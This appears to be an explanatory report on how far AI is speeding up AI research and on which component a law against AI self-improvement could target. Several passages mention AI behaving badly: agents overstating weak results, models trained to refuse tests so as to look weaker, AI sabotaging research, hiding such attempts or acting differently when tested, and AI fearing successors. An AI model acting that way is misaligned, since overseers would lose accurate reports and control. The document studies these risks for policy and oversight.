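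Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. The document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a figure of 1.7 for a later model, Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Without them, Mowshowitz points out, the data could also fit a single jump with the Mythos model and no lasting change in the rate.

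Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and fall to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. A doubling is a reasonable central estimate, but a year of data is too little to show that the higher rate will last.

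The estimate is more surprising in light of an earlier disagreement about how large a productivity gain it would take to double the pace of overall progress. Redwood Research quotes Anthropic as claiming that it would take about a 40-fold gain, roughly ten times what Anthropic was then observing. Redwood guessed that fivefold would be enough, and thought the AI Futures Project's model implied about eightfold. By Redwood's formula, labour must be about 3.7 times as fast to make progress 1.7 times as fast, and Redwood had guessed only 1.55 times for Mythos Preview. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. A true 12-fold gain in all labour would have made progress about 2.9 times as fast. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up the company by as much.

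People told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its view changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

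Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. In a separate review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

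### Research questions without a score

Most tests of AI research give the agent a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without one. The researchers obtained the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional credit for GPUs and full web access. The two papers' original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

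The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The results for the other components were uneven:

| Component | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing problems | Not tested, because people supplied the questions |
| Generating ideas | The agents proposed directions close to those of the original authors |
| Designing experiments | They tested their hypotheses on small datasets that were hand-picked or artificial |
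| Coding and running experiments | They completed all the engineering |
| Interpreting results | They presented negative results from tests that were too weak as substantial findings |

The agents also managed their projects badly. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent.

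The agents failed partly because they responded badly to criticism. They had to send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. But the agents responded by adding caveats to the paper when they needed to redesign the experiments.

Opus 4.8 reached 0.84 of the experts' compute efficiency on TasteVal, where the problem has a clear measure of success. Here it had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer, and it did badly. A researcher who checked the work on the first day and insisted on better data would probably have improved the papers a lot. This may be why AI can greatly speed up a laboratory by assisting researchers but still fail at whole projects.

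Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 might do better.

### What human spending does to the loop

If people still make some of the important decisions, better AI improves only part of a laboratory's research effort. Jaffe and Sherburn worked out what this means for self-sustaining acceleration. In their calculation, better AI makes experiments and AI researchers more productive, but not human researchers. If h is the share of spending that goes to them, the condition from the previous section becomes:

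e × 0.151 + (1 − h − e) × γ > 0.154

As before, e is the share spent on experiments and γ is the return to researcher quality, estimated at 0.15 to 0.3. This version of the condition reproduces Jaffe and Sherburn's published results. The table gives the value γ must exceed.

| Share spent on experiments | No spending on people | A tenth on people | A third on people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
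| 30% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

If a third of spending goes to people and half to experiments, γ would have to be far above its estimated range. If only a tenth goes to people, most of that range is high enough.

Laboratories may now spend close to a third of their research budgets on people. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes 59% to 75%, which leaves 25% to 41% for people. If a laboratory spent a third of its budget on people and more than 30% on experiments, it would be below the threshold for any plausible γ. It could still double its pace, as Anthropic seems to have done, but it would need growing outside inputs to keep accelerating.

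The calculation also holds the shares fixed. When inputs are complements, spending tends to shift towards whichever is scarce. If human judgement became the main limit, companies might pay so much for it that its share rose even as AI did more of the work.

### Whether coding and taste are one skill

Separating coding from research taste may be a mistake. METR's simpler timelines model treats early research taste as continuous with the planning involved in coding, and leaves out more advanced taste. Claude's debugging work supports treating the two as continuous. When it tracked down the setting that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs, it was designing experiments, with results in minutes instead of weeks. AI might therefore take over research decisions in order of how long their results take, starting with those that take less than an hour and moving on to those that take months. OpenAI's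 finding that agents need more steering on more complex tasks fits this view.

In the model, AI can do a fraction f of research tasks. People work only on the rest, so their labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. Raising f from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute and raises that multiplier from 2 to 3.7. Increasing effective compute by the same factor again would raise f to 88% and the multiplier to 8.4, so each step adds more to the multiplier than the last.

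Even so, this feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. Once f is high, the model's assumptions imply that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises labour productivity by at most 0.67%, and each 1% rise in labour productivity raises research output by at most 0.35%. Through the core loop, a 1% efficiency gain therefore raises research output by at most 0.23%, while β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is at least 0.3. The model still predicts 99% automation of AI research around 2032 because it assumes that staff and computing power keep growing. METR says takeoff could be faster if superhuman taste made AI development far more efficient.

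The results from Kirgis and colleagues are evidence against a single skill behind both engineering and research decisions. The agents kept up complicated engineering for days, yet made some of their worst research decisions within the first few hours, so the length of the work can't fully explain them. But the two kinds of work also differed in feedback, because code fails visibly, whereas a badly chosen dataset can produce a plausible result. A single skill that depends heavily on quick feedback could produce the same pattern. A better test would give agents coding tasks and research decisions of similar length, with equally slow feedback.

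### Improvement through many channels

Drexler objects more broadly in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that people connect many specialised tools and use them to build better ones, whereas the traditional picture has one system improving itself. Researchers once worked out by hand the gradients used to adjust a model's parameters, separately for each family of models. Software such as Theano automated this and made neural networks accessible to many more people. Better methods for choosing training settings often need at most a tenth of the compute used by simply trying every combination.

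Some tools improve several components at once. For example, software that keeps good records of past experiments helps researchers design new ones and interpret their results. Anyone looking for the one component that drives progress could miss these shared gains. Drexler expects that removing one bottleneck will make only an incremental difference, while removing all of them would be revolutionary. The five-component example follows the same pattern.

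This account fits METR's finding that AI has so far sped up Anthropic mainly by assisting people. But Drexler doesn't estimate how strong the combined feedback is, and automatic gradients are a one-time gain for the field. People could also remain a bottleneck if they had to choose and connect all the tools, though Drexler points out that coordinating tools is itself a task that AI could take over. The small amount of high-level planning in OpenAI's records suggests that AI had barely begun to do so as of August 2026.

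## Which part a prohibition could target

A law against AI self-improvement has to forbid something specific, which could be an ability, an activity or a rate of progress. Four questions help to compare these options. Does the recursive loop depend on the target? Can the law separate it from work that should stay legal? Can an inspector observe it? Can a laboratory replace it with something else, such as more people, chips or experiments?

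| Target | Does the loop depend on it? | Separable from permitted work? | Observable? | Replaceable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding ability | For today's speed-up, less for lasting acceleration | No, all software needs it | Yes, with standard tests | Partly, by hiring engineers |
| Running experiments unattended | Weakly | Poorly, since overnight jobs are normal | Yes, in computer logs | Yes, by staff who press start |
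| Experimental taste | Probably more than on any other component | No, general models have it | Roughly, with secret tests | Partly, by many cheap experiments |
| Generating ideas and choosing problems | Unclear | Poorly | Hardly at all | Yes, by people, at present |
| The complete cycle without human decisions | Only for full automation | Fairly well | With access to company records | Yes, by a person who approves everything |
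| The rate of progress | It is what the loop produces | Partly, since extra chips also raise it | Late and imprecisely | No |

### Ability, activity and speed in existing texts

AI companies' safety frameworks often set thresholds based on what a model can do. OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement, as Chan and colleagues quoted it in March 2026, covers models whose effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. Google DeepMind's framework recommended high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. Reaching these thresholds leads to safeguards rather than a ban. Companies revise the thresholds, so the wording may have changed since.

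Some bills in the US Congress also define their targets by ability. The AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, as quoted in Fist and colleagues' report for the think tank IFP, would make companies report an internal model that "when unprompted" has shown it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Read literally, "when unprompted" could exempt most of the relevant systems, because they do research when an employee asks them to. Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 is much broader. According to MeriTalk, it would prohibit systems that surpass human intelligence or can subvert shutdown commands, whether or not AI helped to build them, and would pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist.

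Other proposals restrict activities. *A Narrow Path*, the campaign group ControlAI's 2024 plan, requires that no AIs improve other AIs. It would bar AI systems from any major role in AI development but allow minor help, such as correcting typos. The same year, an international group of scientists suggested that no AI system should improve itself or others without "explicit human approval and assistance", according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025).

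*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

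The limit on training compute would soon weaken without the ban on research. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, then after three years a legal training run of 10^24 operations would achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10^25 operations did at the start.

Anthropic's threshold is based on speed, and Chan and colleagues quote it as compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* similarly suggests "AI development speed limits". Under IFP's version of "pacing", the government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them, which could be based on activities or speed. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety research or to wider use of existing AI. IFP says AI could still improve much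 faster than today under such a policy.

### Coding ability and unattended experiments

A ban on AI systems that code well would remove much of the present speed-up, but it would do less to prevent self-sustaining acceleration, because if only coding gets faster, other work soon becomes the bottleneck. The ban would also reach far beyond AI research, since the skill that lets a model repair a training script also lets it repair a hospital's appointment system.

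A narrower rule would forbid companies from using AI to write code for AI development, but its drafters would have to decide how much help is too much. Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot for a ten-line program that tries 500 combinations of training settings overnight and keeps the best. The program is easy to write, but it searches automatically for a better model. Allowing such programs would permit a lot of automated improvement, while forbidding them would interfere with routine work. A critic of *A Narrow Path* similarly complained that its condition would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful.

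The team behind the plan replied that its enforcement policy covers only "found systems", which come from mathematical optimisation rather than from people writing code. A reader asked whether this includes ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AI systems, since optimisation determines their weights. It seems to, so the policy would cover the chatbot that offered to write the ten-line program. The program itself would be exempt if a person wrote it.

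Inspectors could easily test a model's coding ability, but finding AI-written code in a company's programs is harder. Even Anthropic's records miss some of the lines of code Claude writes, and an engineer can retype an AI's suggestion.

Unattended experiments are easier to detect. A computing cluster's scheduling software can record when each job started and which account submitted it. But unattended jobs are normal in weather forecasting and film animation, and they were normal in machine learning long before AI agents, so the law would have to single out jobs that an AI agent decided to start.

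Under the ban, a laboratory could pay people to start training runs. Each run in the data-selection project takes 1,000 seconds, so a person who needs one minute to read a proposal and press start can keep 16 chips busy. The ban would cost the laboratory some salaries and barely slow the loop.

### Experimental taste

Experimental taste looks like a better target than coding because the case for self-sustaining acceleration on fixed chips depends on it more, but it would probably be hard to restrict. Jaffe and Sherburn measured it in ordinary general models and suggest that it may be improving as a by-product of general capability, so a limit on taste in future models would probably limit their general ability too. They also tested GLM 5.3, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, and no government could reliably recall those models.

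A law could instead forbid developers from training models specifically for taste. It might cover, for example, Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion of training AI systems to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments. An inspector could look for such a training set, and few businesses outside AI development would need a model trained on one. But a laboratory could leave its experiment records out of training and show them to the model whenever it planned an experiment. Wang and colleagues found that this greatly improved predictions. Forbidding laboratories from showing models these records would also stop an AI assistant from reading the laboratory's notes.

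TasteVal can test taste separately from coding. Running a model six times on each of the eight tasks would total about $13,500 at Claude Opus 5.5's average cost. Setting up the test costs more, because each task took about 30 hours to design and needs human experts for comparison.

A score like this would be hard to use as a legal limit. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the compute multiplier depends on the tasks, the compute budget, the Coder and the experts chosen for comparison. The intervals are also too wide to show whether most of the best models are above expert level. Claude Opus 5.0 scores below the experts at its lowest reasoning setting and above them at its highest, so the same model could be legal or illegal depending on the setting.

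Developers could also make a model look weaker than it is. TasteVal leaves refused tasks out of a model's score, which is reasonable in a benchmark, but the same rule in a law would encourage companies to train models to refuse. Publishing the tasks would let developers train on them, while keeping them secret would make it hard for a company to challenge its result.

### Many cheap experiments in place of good judgement

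Even if a ban on taste were effective, laboratories could still test large numbers of mediocre ideas, as Si and colleagues did. This takes little compute when each test runs for a few minutes on one chip, but a great deal when each test takes thousands of GPU hours, so losing good taste matters mainly for large experiments.

Compute limits would miss small experiments. The limits in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues apply to single training runs, and monitoring would begin at 10^22 operations. A run in the data-selection project uses 10^17. Si and colleagues' entire ten-round speedrun search took about 2,700 GPU hours, which is just under 10^22 operations even if the chips ran at full capacity throughout. The treaty's ban on research would therefore have to cover this work. Scher and colleagues propose to verify that ban with interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.

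The compute limit would still stop laboratories from testing small discoveries in the largest training runs. This would be a serious obstacle if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable improvements help mainly at large scale. It would matter less for improvements that work equally well in small models.

A ban on using AI for ideas and research priorities would be even harder to enforce. A researcher can ask a chatbot on her phone what to work on next and present the answer as her own. At present the ban would also do little to slow a laboratory, because people already choose the problems, and Anthropic says its employees have far more ideas than it can pursue. The ban would matter more if AI systems became much better than people at choosing problems, but companies would then have a stronger reason to evade it.

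Some decisions leave records. Chan and colleagues propose surveying staff whenever a company makes a major decision, such as launching a training run or dividing compute between teams. Staff would report whether AI supplied the options and whether people adopted its recommendation without significant changes. The answers would be subjective, and researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

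### The complete cycle and the person who signs off

A law could forbid only the complete cycle, in which AI systems choose a question, run and interpret the experiments, and use the results to build a successor, all without any human decision. Ordinary software work, such as repairing an appointment system, would stay legal because it doesn't produce a new AI model. Coding assistants and overnight jobs would also stay legal.

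A laboratory can speed up its research a lot without closing the recursive loop. METR found that Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people. A company could also comply with a ban on closing the loop by employing someone to approve whatever its AI systems proposed. Clymer and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as meaningful approval.

Under the earlier condition for self-sustaining acceleration, spending on people weakens the loop in proportion to their share of the research budget, so a nominal approver would barely weaken it. If a laboratory with an annual budget of $1 billion paid one approver $200,000 a year, that share would be 0.02%. The scientists' red line requires human assistance as well as approval, but unless it specified how much, correcting the layout of a proposal might count as assistance.

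Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. A regulator could test for both by planting faulty proposals among the real ones. Suppose an approver spends almost seven hours a day reading 200 proposals, at two minutes each, and ten contain serious planted errors. An approver who stops only one of the ten exercises little control. Chan and colleagues propose a similar test for a company's monitoring systems, in which an AI system receives instructions to sabotage research and the company counts how often the monitors catch it.

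These tests only measure whether people notice the kinds of error the testers thought of. Approvers may also get worse over time, because people who stop doing research can lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot mistakes. The number of refusals is weaker evidence, because someone who never refuses a proposal may be careless or may be receiving good proposals.

Human approval is more practical for a few large decisions. A company that starts four major training runs a year can spend weeks reviewing each one, and can involve outsiders. Forethought suggests that a responsible third party should sign off on high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. Requiring approval gets harder if a company keeps improving an existing model in small steps, because no single step looks like the creation of a successor. IFP wants government guidelines to specify how much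 human oversight would be needed for models that learn continuously.

Another proposal, from a post quoted by Willison (2026), suggests that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else may. The frontier would not necessarily stop advancing "by definition", as the post claims, because the leader could use a slightly weaker model. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9% more research productivity per ECI point, research with a model three points behind would be about 23% less productive. Rivals could also use the best model to overtake the leader, which would advance the frontier. The post's other argument, that the rule would prevent a dangerous imbalance of power, is more convincing.

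### A limit on the rate of progress

A limit on the speed of AI progress doesn't require anyone to know which component drives the loop. Because the limit applies to the result, a laboratory can't get around it by replacing good judgement with more experiments. But a company could break the limit just by buying many more chips. The law would also have to specify what the company must then stop doing.

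METR took 11 weeks to assess Anthropic's pace of progress and could only place it between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier pace. If the legal limit were twice the earlier pace, that assessment could not establish whether Anthropic had broken it. The result also depends on the comparison period. Anthropic's threshold uses progress from 2018 to 2024, while METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

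An average over a long period can hide a recent acceleration. Suppose the law limits a company's average pace of progress over the previous 12 months to twice normal. After years at a normal pace, the company starts doubling its pace every four months. Its current pace reaches twice normal after four months, but the average takes almost nine months to get there, and by then the company is moving 4.6 times as fast as normal. A shorter period would give an earlier warning but also more false alarms, because capability scores often jump when a company finishes a new model.

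Under Forethought's version, a laboratory would evaluate how fast it could advance. That could avoid the delay, but the evaluation would depend on the same forecasting models, whose results are very sensitive to small changes in their assumptions. Any speed limit would also have to cover unreleased models, or a company could appear slow by keeping its best systems private.

### What companies could report

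Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Outsiders can run some of the tests and make rough estimates from public information, but companies hold most of the data.

| Indicator | Who has the data | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI scores on research tasks | Companies and outside testers | Tasks may leak into training data and leave out messy work |
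| People, AI and mixed teams compared | Whoever runs the trial | Results depend on how skilled the people are |
| Monitors' success at catching planned sabotage | Companies | It does not show whether AI would attempt sabotage unprompted |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Companies and outside testers | Models may recognise a test and behave better |
| Gains in compute efficiency | Companies, with outside estimates | Larger training runs can look like better algorithms |
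| Staff reports of productivity | Companies | People misjudge their own gains |
| AI's role in major decisions | Companies | Staff may understate it |
| How researchers spend their time | Companies | It misses thinking away from the screen |
| Defects in AI-produced work | Companies | Checks may be better at finding human mistakes |
| AI attempts to subvert research | Companies | AI systems may hide their attempts |
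| Number and performance of researchers | Companies, partly public | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
| Use of compute by activity | Companies, with rough outside estimates | More efficient models need less compute for the same work |
| Compute's share of research spending | Companies | Chip prices and waste also change it |
| Actions AI may take without approval | Companies | Actual practice may differ from the written rules |

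Records of researchers' time could show which work people still do. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting them with software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. If researchers moved from designing experiments to reviewing AI output, that would be strong evidence of automation. But if the time a researcher spends on design fell from ten hours a week to one, that drop alone could mean either that AI had taken over her decisions or that it was helping her make the same decisions faster.

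Spending is easier to measure but can be harder to interpret. If a laboratory spends $700 million on compute and $300 million on everything else, compute is 70% of its spending. If the price of compute then halves and the laboratory buys the same amount, that share falls to 54%, even though people and AI systems are doing the same work as before.

Spending on AI assistants has similar problems. OpenAI's AI spending per researcher accelerated sharply in late July 2026. Willison guesses that this was when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the rise may reflect the new model's price as well as the extra work it did. Spending can also fall without any loss of automation. In preliminary experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn cut the cost of running the Researcher to about a fifth by making better use of stored prompts, with no change in measured performance.

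IFP wants companies to publish how much compute they use for experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. This figure relates more directly to experimental taste, and it would show how much laboratories rely on AI judgement. But companies would have to decide who designed an experiment when a person changed one line of an AI system's plan, and they could choose the answer that suited them.

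Even accurate figures could give too little warning. Chan and colleagues point out that many of their indicators measure automation after it has happened. If people had only one important job left, such as setting the direction of research, automating it could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the figures. The number of researchers might even rise beforehand, because their remaining work would become more valuable. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend considering several indicators together. For example, growth in AI's role in major decisions would be more worrying if defects in its work were also becoming more common.

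Companies may also understate automation if they fear government intervention, so outsiders would need to check their figures. According to IFP, state laws in California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but don't require disclosures specific to automated research. IFP recommends that companies publish most technical data voluntarily and that legal requirements apply mainly to risk management and incident reports.

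### Acting early or waiting

Scher and colleagues want to halt AI progress before AI systems can automate AI research. They warn that automated research might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. They also argue that monitoring will get harder the longer governments wait, partly because chips will spread more widely. They accept that a halt would require large sacrifices, including some useful AI capabilities and the US lead in AI. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

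The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks* in June 2026. In September, its director of policy, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on AI companies to immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement.

Others mainly want governments and companies to be able to stop if necessary. *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (Isidore, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the industry needs a "brake pedal". In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark compared the world's position to driving a car with an accelerator but no brake or sophisticated instruments. That is a good argument for better monitoring, but it doesn't settle which activity a ban should cover.

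Opponents of component bans can argue that a rule about one component tends either to cover ordinary work, such as the ten-line program, or to leave an easy way around it, such as the nominal approver. Supporters could reply that a law with gaps can still slow companies down, because hiring approvers or running ten times as many large experiments takes money and time. However, the companies most willing to exploit the gaps would lose the least.

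Another objection is that the loop may be too weak to justify a ban. IFP notes that, as of August 2026, Anthropic's own tests showed a recent acceleration in AI capabilities but Epoch AI's independent tests did not. It adds that even full automation might only keep progress at its current rate. METR's later assessment is stronger evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but it doesn't establish that the acceleration could sustain itself without more chips or staff. If it can't, a ban would delay new medicines and economic growth to prevent a self-sustaining loop that would not have occurred anyway.

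Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives a different reason to expect less self-improvement, which is that AI systems may have the same reason as people to fear a more capable successor that could threaten them. Salib concludes that regulators should concentrate more on other risks. The argument may hold for systems that decide for themselves whether to build a successor, but it is less reassuring about the research that companies direct today, which can continue as long as the systems do what researchers ask.

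IFP proposes conditional limits so that people who expect strong acceleration and people who don't can agree on a policy. Those who think the loop is weak would give up little by accepting a limit they expect no company to reach, while those who think it is strong would have a plan ready before they needed it. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to develop the thresholds with companies and outside experts. They would have to choose a measure that gives enough warning and that companies can't easily manipulate.
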